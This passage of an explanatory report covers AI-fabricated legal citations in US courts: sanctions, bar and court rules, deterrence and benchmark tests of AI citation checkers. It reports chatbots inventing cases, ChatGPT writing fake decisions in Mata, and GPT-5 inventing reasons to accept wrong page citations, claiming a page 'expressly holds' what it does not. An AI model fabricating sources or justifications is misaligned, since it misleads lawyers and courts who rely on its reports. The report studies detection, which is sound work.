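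In *Noland*, the court refused to award the opponents' legal fees because they had neither noticed nor reported the fake citations. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) says this may be the first decision to address whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's AI-generated citations. The ruling gives opponents a financial reason to check, which could increase the number of errors reported to courts.

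#### The largest penalty

*Couvrette*, an Oregon lawsuit, was a family dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained fabricated quotations. According to Vaquill, the $110,204.38 payment in the case was the largest in any US entry on Charlotin's list as of October 10, 2026. The next largest was $85,567.75, in a group of Florida cases.

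Most of the money, $94,704.38, was for the defendants' legal fees. The rest was a $15,500 fine calculated from a price list by the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025), which charges $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The federal judge counted 15 fake cases and eight quotations:

*15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500*

The state court has not always followed its own list. Law & Crime reports that in a later case the formula gave a fine of at least $16,500, but the court limited it to $10,000. The lawyer had given a detailed explanation and introduced new office procedures.

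Some larger figures are misleading. Law Firm Newswire's *Federal Judge Orders Additional $1.6 Million in Fees in RICO Case* (2025), a press release for the winning side, mentions the defendant's use of ChatGPT in its title. The $1.6 million covered legal fees and costs in a racketeering case that the defendant, himself a lawyer, had lost. His fine for missed deadlines and filings with false citations was $1,000.

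Penalties may also go unpaid. By June 12, 2026, the lead lawyer in *Couvrette* had not paid the $15,500, and the judge ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. He later said he had never used AI, and the plaintiffs have appealed. A New York judge ordered another lawyer, who had given the "runaround" to the lawyers trying to collect it, to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

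#### Penalties other than money

Some of the harshest sanctions are nonmonetary. An Alabama federal court suspended a lawyer from practising there for three months, and another ordered a lawyer to file its ruling about his misconduct in every case he handled for a year, according to UIC Law Library. Ropes & Gray reports that a judge in an Oklahoma case ordered lawyers to file new pleadings written entirely by humans.

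Dismissal or a default judgment can cost far more than any fine, but the client bears that cost. Rule 11 does not allow a court to fine clients for their lawyers' bad legal arguments, but dismissal can still penalize them. The judge in *Couvrette* thought dismissal was justified because the lead plaintiff had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. In other cases, the client may not have known that anyone was using AI.

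### Rules meant to prevent false citations

The American Bar Association's main guidance is Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. It applies the existing professional rules to generative AI and does not create new ones. Under the opinion, lawyers must:

- understand the benefits and risks of a tool or rely on someone who does,
- review AI output carefully before using it in court,
- get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into some AI tools, and
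- set clear policies on AI if they manage a firm.

The opinion doesn't set a minimum amount of checking, because how much is enough depends on the tool and the task. State bar associations have published their own guidance. The Oregon bar tells lawyers to review any AI output that contains a citation or quotation, and the Washington bar's guidance covers competent use of AI and honesty towards courts, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

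Many judges have gone further with standing orders, which apply to every case they handle. Ehrlich found that a national list in August 2025 included 106 orders, rules and policies requiring disclosure of AI use. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld, in Los Angeles, requires anyone who uses generative AI for any part of a filing to attach a declaration disclosing that use and certifying that they have checked the content.

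Disclosure orders are much more common than bans. Ropes & Gray's tracker has 190 entries that require disclosure or verification, 479 that suggest caution, and five that prohibit AI. Some of these entries are rulings about individual filings rather than general rules.

The Tenth Circuit requires human review of filings that use AI, while the Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a certification rule. The Ninth Circuit's general rules don't regulate how someone produces a filing, but the court ordered the firm in *LNU v. Blanche* to provide certifications for two years. Florida's state courts require signers to vouch for their citations whether or not they used AI.

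People without lawyers have less guidance. Bar associations write their opinions for lawyers, who account for a minority of recorded cases. Orders such as Blumenfeld's also apply to people who represent themselves, but those people have to know the orders exist. Bloomberg Government reports that law schools such as Cornell and Stanford use AI tools to teach low-income people how to conduct a case. A short warning on the court's upload page would probably reach more people without lawyers.

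### Do courts need special rules for AI?

Supporters of special rules can point out that many people who file hallucinations say they didn't know AI could invent cases. Having to state on a form whether they have checked each citation would warn them before they file. Disclosure could also help judges decide which filings to check first. A single rule for all courts would be easier to follow than dozens of separate orders.

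The main argument against special rules is that filing a false citation is already a violation. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit explained that lawyers break the rules by signing and filing a document with false citations, not by using AI to research or draft it. Courts therefore don't need to determine where an error came from. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations without expressly finding that they had used AI, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026).

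Disclosure rules also depend on people knowing that they used AI. The local lawyers in *Withers* would have disclosed nothing, because their colleagues hadn't told them about the AI use. Someone who copied a case from an AI summary in a search engine might not realise that they had to disclose it. Yet people who check their AI drafts carefully would still have to disclose.

A general rule like Florida's avoids most of these problems. It adds little to a lawyer's existing duties, but it states them in words that people without legal training can understand. It still might not prevent many errors. Sethi's firm had banned AI and told its writers to check every citation, but the false cases got through. No one seems to have published a comparison of courts with and without such rules.

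### Does punishment deter?

Recorded cases increased while the largest penalties grew. The fine in *Mata* was $5,000 in 2023. In May 2025, the $31,100 sanction in *Lacey* seemed to be the largest yet, and less than a year later the total in *Couvrette* was more than three times as high. Ehrlich had expected *Mata* to warn other lawyers, but later wrote, "I was wrong".

Some judges have concluded that small, predictable fines are not enough. In *Couvrette*, the judge added legal fees to the fine partly because a lawyer who knew the fine for citing a fake case might decide that the time saved was worth the risk.

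A rough calculation with invented numbers supports this concern. Suppose that checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, that one unchecked brief in ten contains a false citation, and that courts find and fine one in 20 of those. The chance of a fine is then 0.5%, so the fine alone would justify the hour of checking only if it were at least $60,000. If courts caught twice as many errors, $30,000 would be enough. Lawyers also risk losing a client or their licence, so the real threshold should be lower. But when few people are caught, better detection may be cheaper and fairer than punishing those few severely.

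#### Why the totals don't settle it

The changes in the number of cases don't show whether sanctions worked. Cases rose while use of AI was growing quickly and judges were becoming better at noticing the errors, and there might have been even more without sanctions. Sanctions could explain the decline during 2026, but so could better AI tools or fewer written rulings.

Record penalties are also a poor measure of how strict courts have become, because the largest of many penalties will usually exceed the largest of a few. Four of the 524 US cases in 2025, or about 0.8%, led to penalties above $50,000. At the same rate, the chance of at least one such penalty among the 48 cases in 2023 and 2024 would have been 31%. So the records could have risen even if judges had not become stricter.

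Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants is a little more informative. Lawyers face larger fines and can lose their licences, and they are more likely to read about other people's sanctions. If fear of punishment had a large effect, lawyers' share of recorded cases should have fallen. The table combines Vaquill's counts of cases involving lawyers with the national totals from earlier sections.

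| Year | Cases involving lawyers | All US cases | Lawyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 11 | 36% |
| 2024 | 14 | 37 | 38% |
| 2025 | 207 | 524 | 40% |
| 2026, to October | 361 | About 920 | 39% |

The share hardly changed, which is weak evidence against a large deterrent effect on lawyers in particular. Other changes could have hidden such an effect; for example, lawyers may have adopted AI faster than self-represented litigants did, or judges may have become more willing to write about lawyers' errors.

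#### People who do it again

Several lawyers have repeated the mistake. Wilson filed AI hallucinations in a Louisiana bankruptcy court in March 2026, two months after she apologised to Aycock. The court in *Withers* had not yet sanctioned her, so this shows only that an embarrassing hearing did not stop her. Punishment failed more clearly in *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case against the founder of the bedding company MyPillow. His lawyer had to pay $3,000 for a brief with nearly 30 defective citations, and the court later imposed another sanction for repeated errors, according to Spill's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*.

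These cases attract attention because they are extreme, and they don't show how often punishment works. A lawyer who is fined and checks every citation from then on will never appear on the list again, but neither will one who keeps making mistakes that nobody notices.

Punishment could make errors harder to find. If admitting to AI use leads to a large fine and a bar referral, a lawyer may prefer to blame a typing error, as Sethi did. Courts try to prevent this by promising lighter sanctions for honesty, but that works only if the lawyer believes the court will keep its promise and would discover a lie.

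Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, which would allow a better test. Researchers could compare lawyers whose false citations came before strict judges with similar lawyers who only received a warning, then check a sample of both groups' filings over the next year. They could test certification orders the same way, by comparing judges in one district who issue them with judges who don't. In both tests, researchers would need to check the filings directly, because a judge who cares enough to issue such an order may also catch more errors.

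## Can software catch false citations?

Software can catch most invented cases, but it is much less reliable at telling whether a real decision supports what a brief says. In a test by Liu and colleagues at Princeton, GPT-5 with search tools found every citation to a nonexistent case but only about half of the wrong page numbers. More than half of its warnings were false alarms. No US court seems to have announced that it checks citations automatically as people file them.

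### The steps of a citation check

Verma tested language models on citations from real court opinions and briefs, after altering some of them. In this one, the pincite should be 1464:

*Technical Resource Services v. Dornier Medical Systems*, 134 F.3d 1458, 1467 (11th Cir. 1998)

The opinion cited the case for the rule that "it is the duty of the courts to attempt to harmonize" a jury's answers when they seem to conflict. A full check has five steps.

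| Step | In this example | What a program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the case | 134 F.3d 1458 leads to a real decision | A list of reporters and a database of decisions |
| Match the name | The opinion wrote "Technical Res. Servs.", which matches once spelled out | A way to recognise abbreviations |
| Open the page | Page 1467 is part of the decision | The full text, with the official page breaks |
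| Compare the quotation | The quoted words are on page 1464 | A text search that allows for brackets and omissions |
| Judge the support | Page 1467 is about a company's business reasons in an antitrust dispute | A person or model able to follow a legal argument |

The first two steps don't require a language model. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a free service that finds the citations in a text and looks them up among the roughly 18.1 million in CourtListener. The project analysed more than 50 million citations to build the part that recognises them.

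Matching case names is difficult. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a journalist's test of that checker on a brief containing both real and made-up citations. It caught the made-up ones but also rejected some real cases because he had abbreviated their names. A more tolerant program would avoid this but might miss small errors, such as "Gieg v. DRR, Inc." for *Gieg v. DDR, Inc.*, which Liu and colleagues found in a brief from before ChatGPT.

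Software that has the original text can easily check quotations against it, which is tedious for people. Filevine describes a Michigan case, *Nai v. National Asset Mortgage*, in which a lawyer quoted a federal time limit as running from "the first occurrence of the violation". The statute doesn't contain the word "first", which the lawyer had used to argue that two years of the other side's claims were too late.

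The last step is the hardest. Page 1467 of the *Technical Resource Services* decision also discusses the jury's verdict, so it looks relevant to someone who skims it.

A citation can pass all five steps even if a later court has overruled the decision. Lawyers check for this with a citator, such as Westlaw's KeyCite or Lexis's Shepard's, which tracks how later courts have treated each case. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law.

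### Princeton's benchmark

To compare checkers, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a collection of 1,300 short texts in which they knew which citations were false. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them:

- For nonexistent cases, they combined made-up reporters with random numbers, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183".
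- For mismatched names, they swapped in the name or number of another real case, and did so throughout the brief so that a model couldn't find the correct version elsewhere.
- For wrong pincites, they chose an earlier page of the same decision.
- For misquotations, they replaced one or two words with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions".
- For misrepresented cases, they had a language model change what the brief said the court had decided.

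The other 300 texts come from an earlier study in which language models wrote statements about real cases. The researchers checked all 300 in Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

The models with tools could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web, and open decisions and search inside them. They had up to 30 steps per text and kept a written record of which citations they had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled. The models without tools had to rely on the text and what they had learned in training.

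In the results below, recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right.

| Model | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision without tools | Precision with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
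| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8% | not tested | 76.1% |

The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its own software instead of theirs. For every 100 planted errors, it would find about 63 and raise about 20 false alarms, while GPT-5 with tools would find about 84 and raise about 122. A lawyer checking a brief before filing it might prefer GPT-5, because missing an error could lead to a sanction. A court clerk with hundreds of briefs to check would probably prefer Claude Code.

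Both would look worse on ordinary briefs. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are false, so a warning has a good chance of being right. If only one citation in 100 were false and Claude Code kept flagging correct ones at the same rate, about nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

Recall also depended on the kind of error:

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
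|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Misquotation | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Misrepresented case | 83% | 60% | 46% |
| Wrong pincite | 53% | 19% | 19% |

The perfect scores for nonexistent cases are less impressive than they seem, because those citations used made-up reporters, which a program could catch with a list of real ones. Chatbots usually invent citations that use real reporters, and these citations often lead to an unrelated decision, as the one for "Varghese" did in *Mata*. The citations with mismatched names imitate this error better, and GPT-5 and Gemini caught all of them too.

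A more serious gap in the benchmark is that its planted fakes don't seem to include the kind that is hardest to disprove, an invented decision with a plausible Westlaw number. The researchers altered only citations that were in CourtListener, and most of the missing ones had Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A checker that accepted every unfamiliar Westlaw number would do well on this test and could miss many fakes in real filings.

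### Real cases flagged as fake

The scored part of the benchmark contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models treat a failed lookup as proof of fabrication, while stronger ones look elsewhere. This probably explains why search tools lowered Gemini's precision.

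One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. GPT-5 didn't find it in CourtListener, so it searched the web and found a document from another federal case that cited the same decision. It also got no results from Google Scholar, but correctly treated this as inconclusive because the decision was unpublished.

As more false citations get into the record, a citation in another court document will become weaker evidence that a case is real. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a judge's order cited two invented cases, and a program that found them there might have accepted them as real. The document that GPT-5 found was from a case that began in 2014, when court documents were much less likely to contain invented citations.

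Claude Code, by contrast, searched for a decision's content when its Westlaw number returned no result. This helped it avoid false alarms, but it didn't check the number itself, so a real case with a wrong Westlaw number could pass.

GPT-5 also missed errors because it didn't finish checking. In a group of misses the researchers examined, 37% happened because it ran out of steps, and another 31% because it made mistakes such as stopping before it had checked every citation. It often wasted steps by repeating a lookup that had already failed. GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and the typical excerpt had only two citations. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would take about 300 steps. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

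### Judging a page the model already has

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores for wrong pincites to missing page numbers in free databases. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Verma's study received the text of the cited page and still missed many errors.

Verma took citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered them in three ways. The easiest change to detect replaced the cited case with a random one. A harder version used another case that the same opinion had cited earlier, and the hardest changed only the page number. The model then classified each citation by whether the cited text supported the claim. Legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the "wrong" pages may support the claim.

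| Change to the citation | Errors caught in court opinions | Errors caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Random other case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same opinion | 74–93% | not tested |
| Wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The ranges cover 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A wrong page number is usually a minor error, but it is a useful test because, like a misrepresented case, it leads to real text on the right subject that doesn't support the claim.

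When GPT-5 missed a wrong page, it often invented a reason for accepting it. For the *Technical Resource Services* citation, it wrote that page 1467 "expressly holds" that the court must adopt a consistent view of the jury's answers, but the page contains no such statement. About two thirds of the missed errors came with this sort of explanation. That makes the mistake worse, because a lawyer who reads the explanation may think the model has found the passage.

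An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the altered pincites accompanied a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. If, hypothetically, 60% of the errors it missed in court opinions included a quotation, searching for the quoted words first would raise its recall from 55.5% to about 80%. The software would have to match each quotation to its citation, and it would raise some false alarms when a lawyer had legitimately shortened the quoted text.

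Verma instead told the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. Every model caught more wrong pages but also flagged more correct citations. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false positive rate (the share of correct citations it wrongly flagged) tripled from 12% to 36% on court opinions. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since that model caught 51.5% of wrong pages, up from 36.5%, while its false positive rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

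Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, so both may understate what software can now do. But more capable models did not always do better. Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models, apparently because it flagged citations less readily.

### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, all with pincites, and two of the pages are wrong. With the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 36.5% for wrong pages in court opinions and a false positive rate of 4.1%. On average, it would produce:

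*errors found: 2 × 0.365 = 0.7*

*false alarms: 38 × 0.041 = 1.6*

GPT-4o had the highest recall, 60.6%, but a false positive rate of 34.9%. The table also includes Opus 4.6 with the stricter instructions and GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The last column assumes that a model's chance of catching one error doesn't depend on whether it catches the other.

| Model | Wrong pages found, of 2 | False alarms | Chance of missing both errors |
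|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter instructions | 1.0 | 1.9 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 1.2 | 5.0 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 13.3 | 16% |

With GPT-4o, a lawyer would have to read 14 or 15 decisions to find one error, and might stop taking the warnings seriously. GPT-5.4 finds as many errors with far fewer false alarms. Opus 4.6 flags only two or three citations, which the lawyer could check in a few minutes. But with any of these models, a lawyer who read only the flagged citations would probably still file at least one wrong page.

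These rates come from court opinions, and models did better on briefs. At the rates for briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would find 1.7 of the two errors and raise 4.5 false alarms. The results for briefs are less certain because only 145 of the citations with pincites in Verma's collection came from briefs.

### Access to decisions

Incomplete databases limit how well software can catch fake citations, although Verma writes that database lookups largely solve the problem. CourtListener could not find about 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Lawyers wrote those briefs before ChatGPT, so nearly all the citations were presumably real.

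US judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. The journalist who tested LawDroid's checker got the message that a citation was not in CourtListener both for made-up cases and for real ones that had only a Westlaw number.

Official page numbers are another obstacle. Many of them come from commercial publishers' printed volumes, and about 20% of the decisions that the Princeton models opened had no page numbers or no usable text. One brief quoted two phrases from the Supreme Court's *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited pages 608–09 for both. A copy with page numbers would have let GPT-5 check this almost immediately, but the CourtListener copy where it found both phrases has no page breaks. After 28 steps, it found a document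 online that put one phrase on page 605 and the other on page 608, but it still didn't decide whether the cited pages were right.

Canada has a simpler system. CanLII, a nonprofit that the country's law societies maintain, offers free access to judgments from every Canadian jurisdiction, with generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A US judge can't assume that someone without a Westlaw subscription can check a case as easily. But in May 2026 Liu and colleagues noted that CanLII does not allow automated agents, so it is more useful to people checking citations than to free software.

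O'Diah (2026), in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, announced a free connector that lets Claude and other AI agents search CourtListener's decisions and PACER data. Claude Code had a CourtListener connector in the Princeton test and still missed more than a third of the planted errors, so O'Diah is too optimistic in answering "No problem" to people who need citations verified.

### Vendors' own tests

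Lawyers can buy many citation checkers, some of which work inside Microsoft Word. ABA Journal describes one, from Benchly, that uses fixed rules to look for hallucinated citations and formatting mistakes. Clearbrief compares each sentence with the source it cites and gives a low score when the source doesn't seem to support it. If Clearbrief can't display a case that only Westlaw has, the user can upload a copy, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). Clearbrief also creates a report for supervisors, with notes on why the reviewer ignored a warning. Such a report could have helped Sullivan & Cromwell, where a review missed errors and the firm had to work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

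None of these features shows how accurate a checker is. Filevine's test of its own software, LOIS, is more detailed than most marketing, but it used only filings that courts had already criticised. LOIS flagged about 12 citations per filing and classed 8.4% of all the citations it checked as severe problems. Filevine says that some of the flagged citations were not confirmed hallucinations, and that it did not measure how many errors LOIS missed or how many correct citations it flagged.

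LOIS found at least one problem in every filing, which Filevine presents as a success. Among the filings with the most citations, the lowest share of citations flagged was about 9%. Some of those flags may have been false alarms. A checker that flagged citations at random could also flag at least one in every long brief.

Filevine recommends running every court document through a tool like LOIS. It released LOIS in September 2026, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), so it had a reason to publish encouraging results. Public agencies could test such products on LePhantomCite before buying them, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The agencies should add some plausible invented Westlaw numbers to the test, and some whole briefs from before 2022 to measure false alarms.

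### Screening at filing

Courts currently leave most of the checking to the people who file, including under the new rules in the 10th Circuit and Florida. Several writers would rather have courts catch false citations before they enter the record:

- Liu and colleagues propose automated screening at or before filing, so that court staff can spend more time helping people without lawyers.
- Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, would require people to submit the cited cases with the filing, for software to review.
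- An article in the National Law Review suggests requiring every electronic filing to link its citations to authoritative sources.

Links to cited cases would make invented ones easy to expose, but wouldn't show whether a real case supports the claim. Copies of the decisions would help the court check that, as long as it compared them with an independent source. When the court in *Mata* ordered copies, the lawyers submitted decisions that ChatGPT had written.

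Automatic rejection would be a mistake. If lookups fail for 10% of real citations, an accurate brief with 40 citations would have about four that the software couldn't find. A better system would show those citations to the filer and ask for a correction or a copy of each decision. Anyone who has read a case before citing it should be able to provide a copy. People who don't know that chatbots invent cases would also learn of the problem while they can still fix it.

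The closest existing tool seems to be software that Stanford and Los Angeles County developed to screen default judgments for defects. It checks whether a creditor's paperwork justifies the judgment, a different task from verifying case law.

eCourtDate's *AI Filing Detection Software* advertises a product for courts that flags fabricated citations before they enter the record and leaves every decision to court staff. Clearbrief lists courts among its users, but they may be using it to check their own drafts. In a December 2025 survey of 112 federal judges, 15.5% said they used AI to review documents, according to NYSBA's *AI and the Courts*. That figure doesn't measure how many used it to check the parties' citations.

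Cost may be one reason for the slow start. Slomanson (2026), in *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget*, warns that the new expectation that California's judges verify citations could strain their limited resources. Looking up citations costs little, but someone still has to deal with the results.

Screening could also make the remaining errors harder to notice, because judges and opponents would no longer find invented cases that make them suspicious of the rest of a brief. A court that introduced screening would have to tell them that the software had confirmed only that the cited cases exist.
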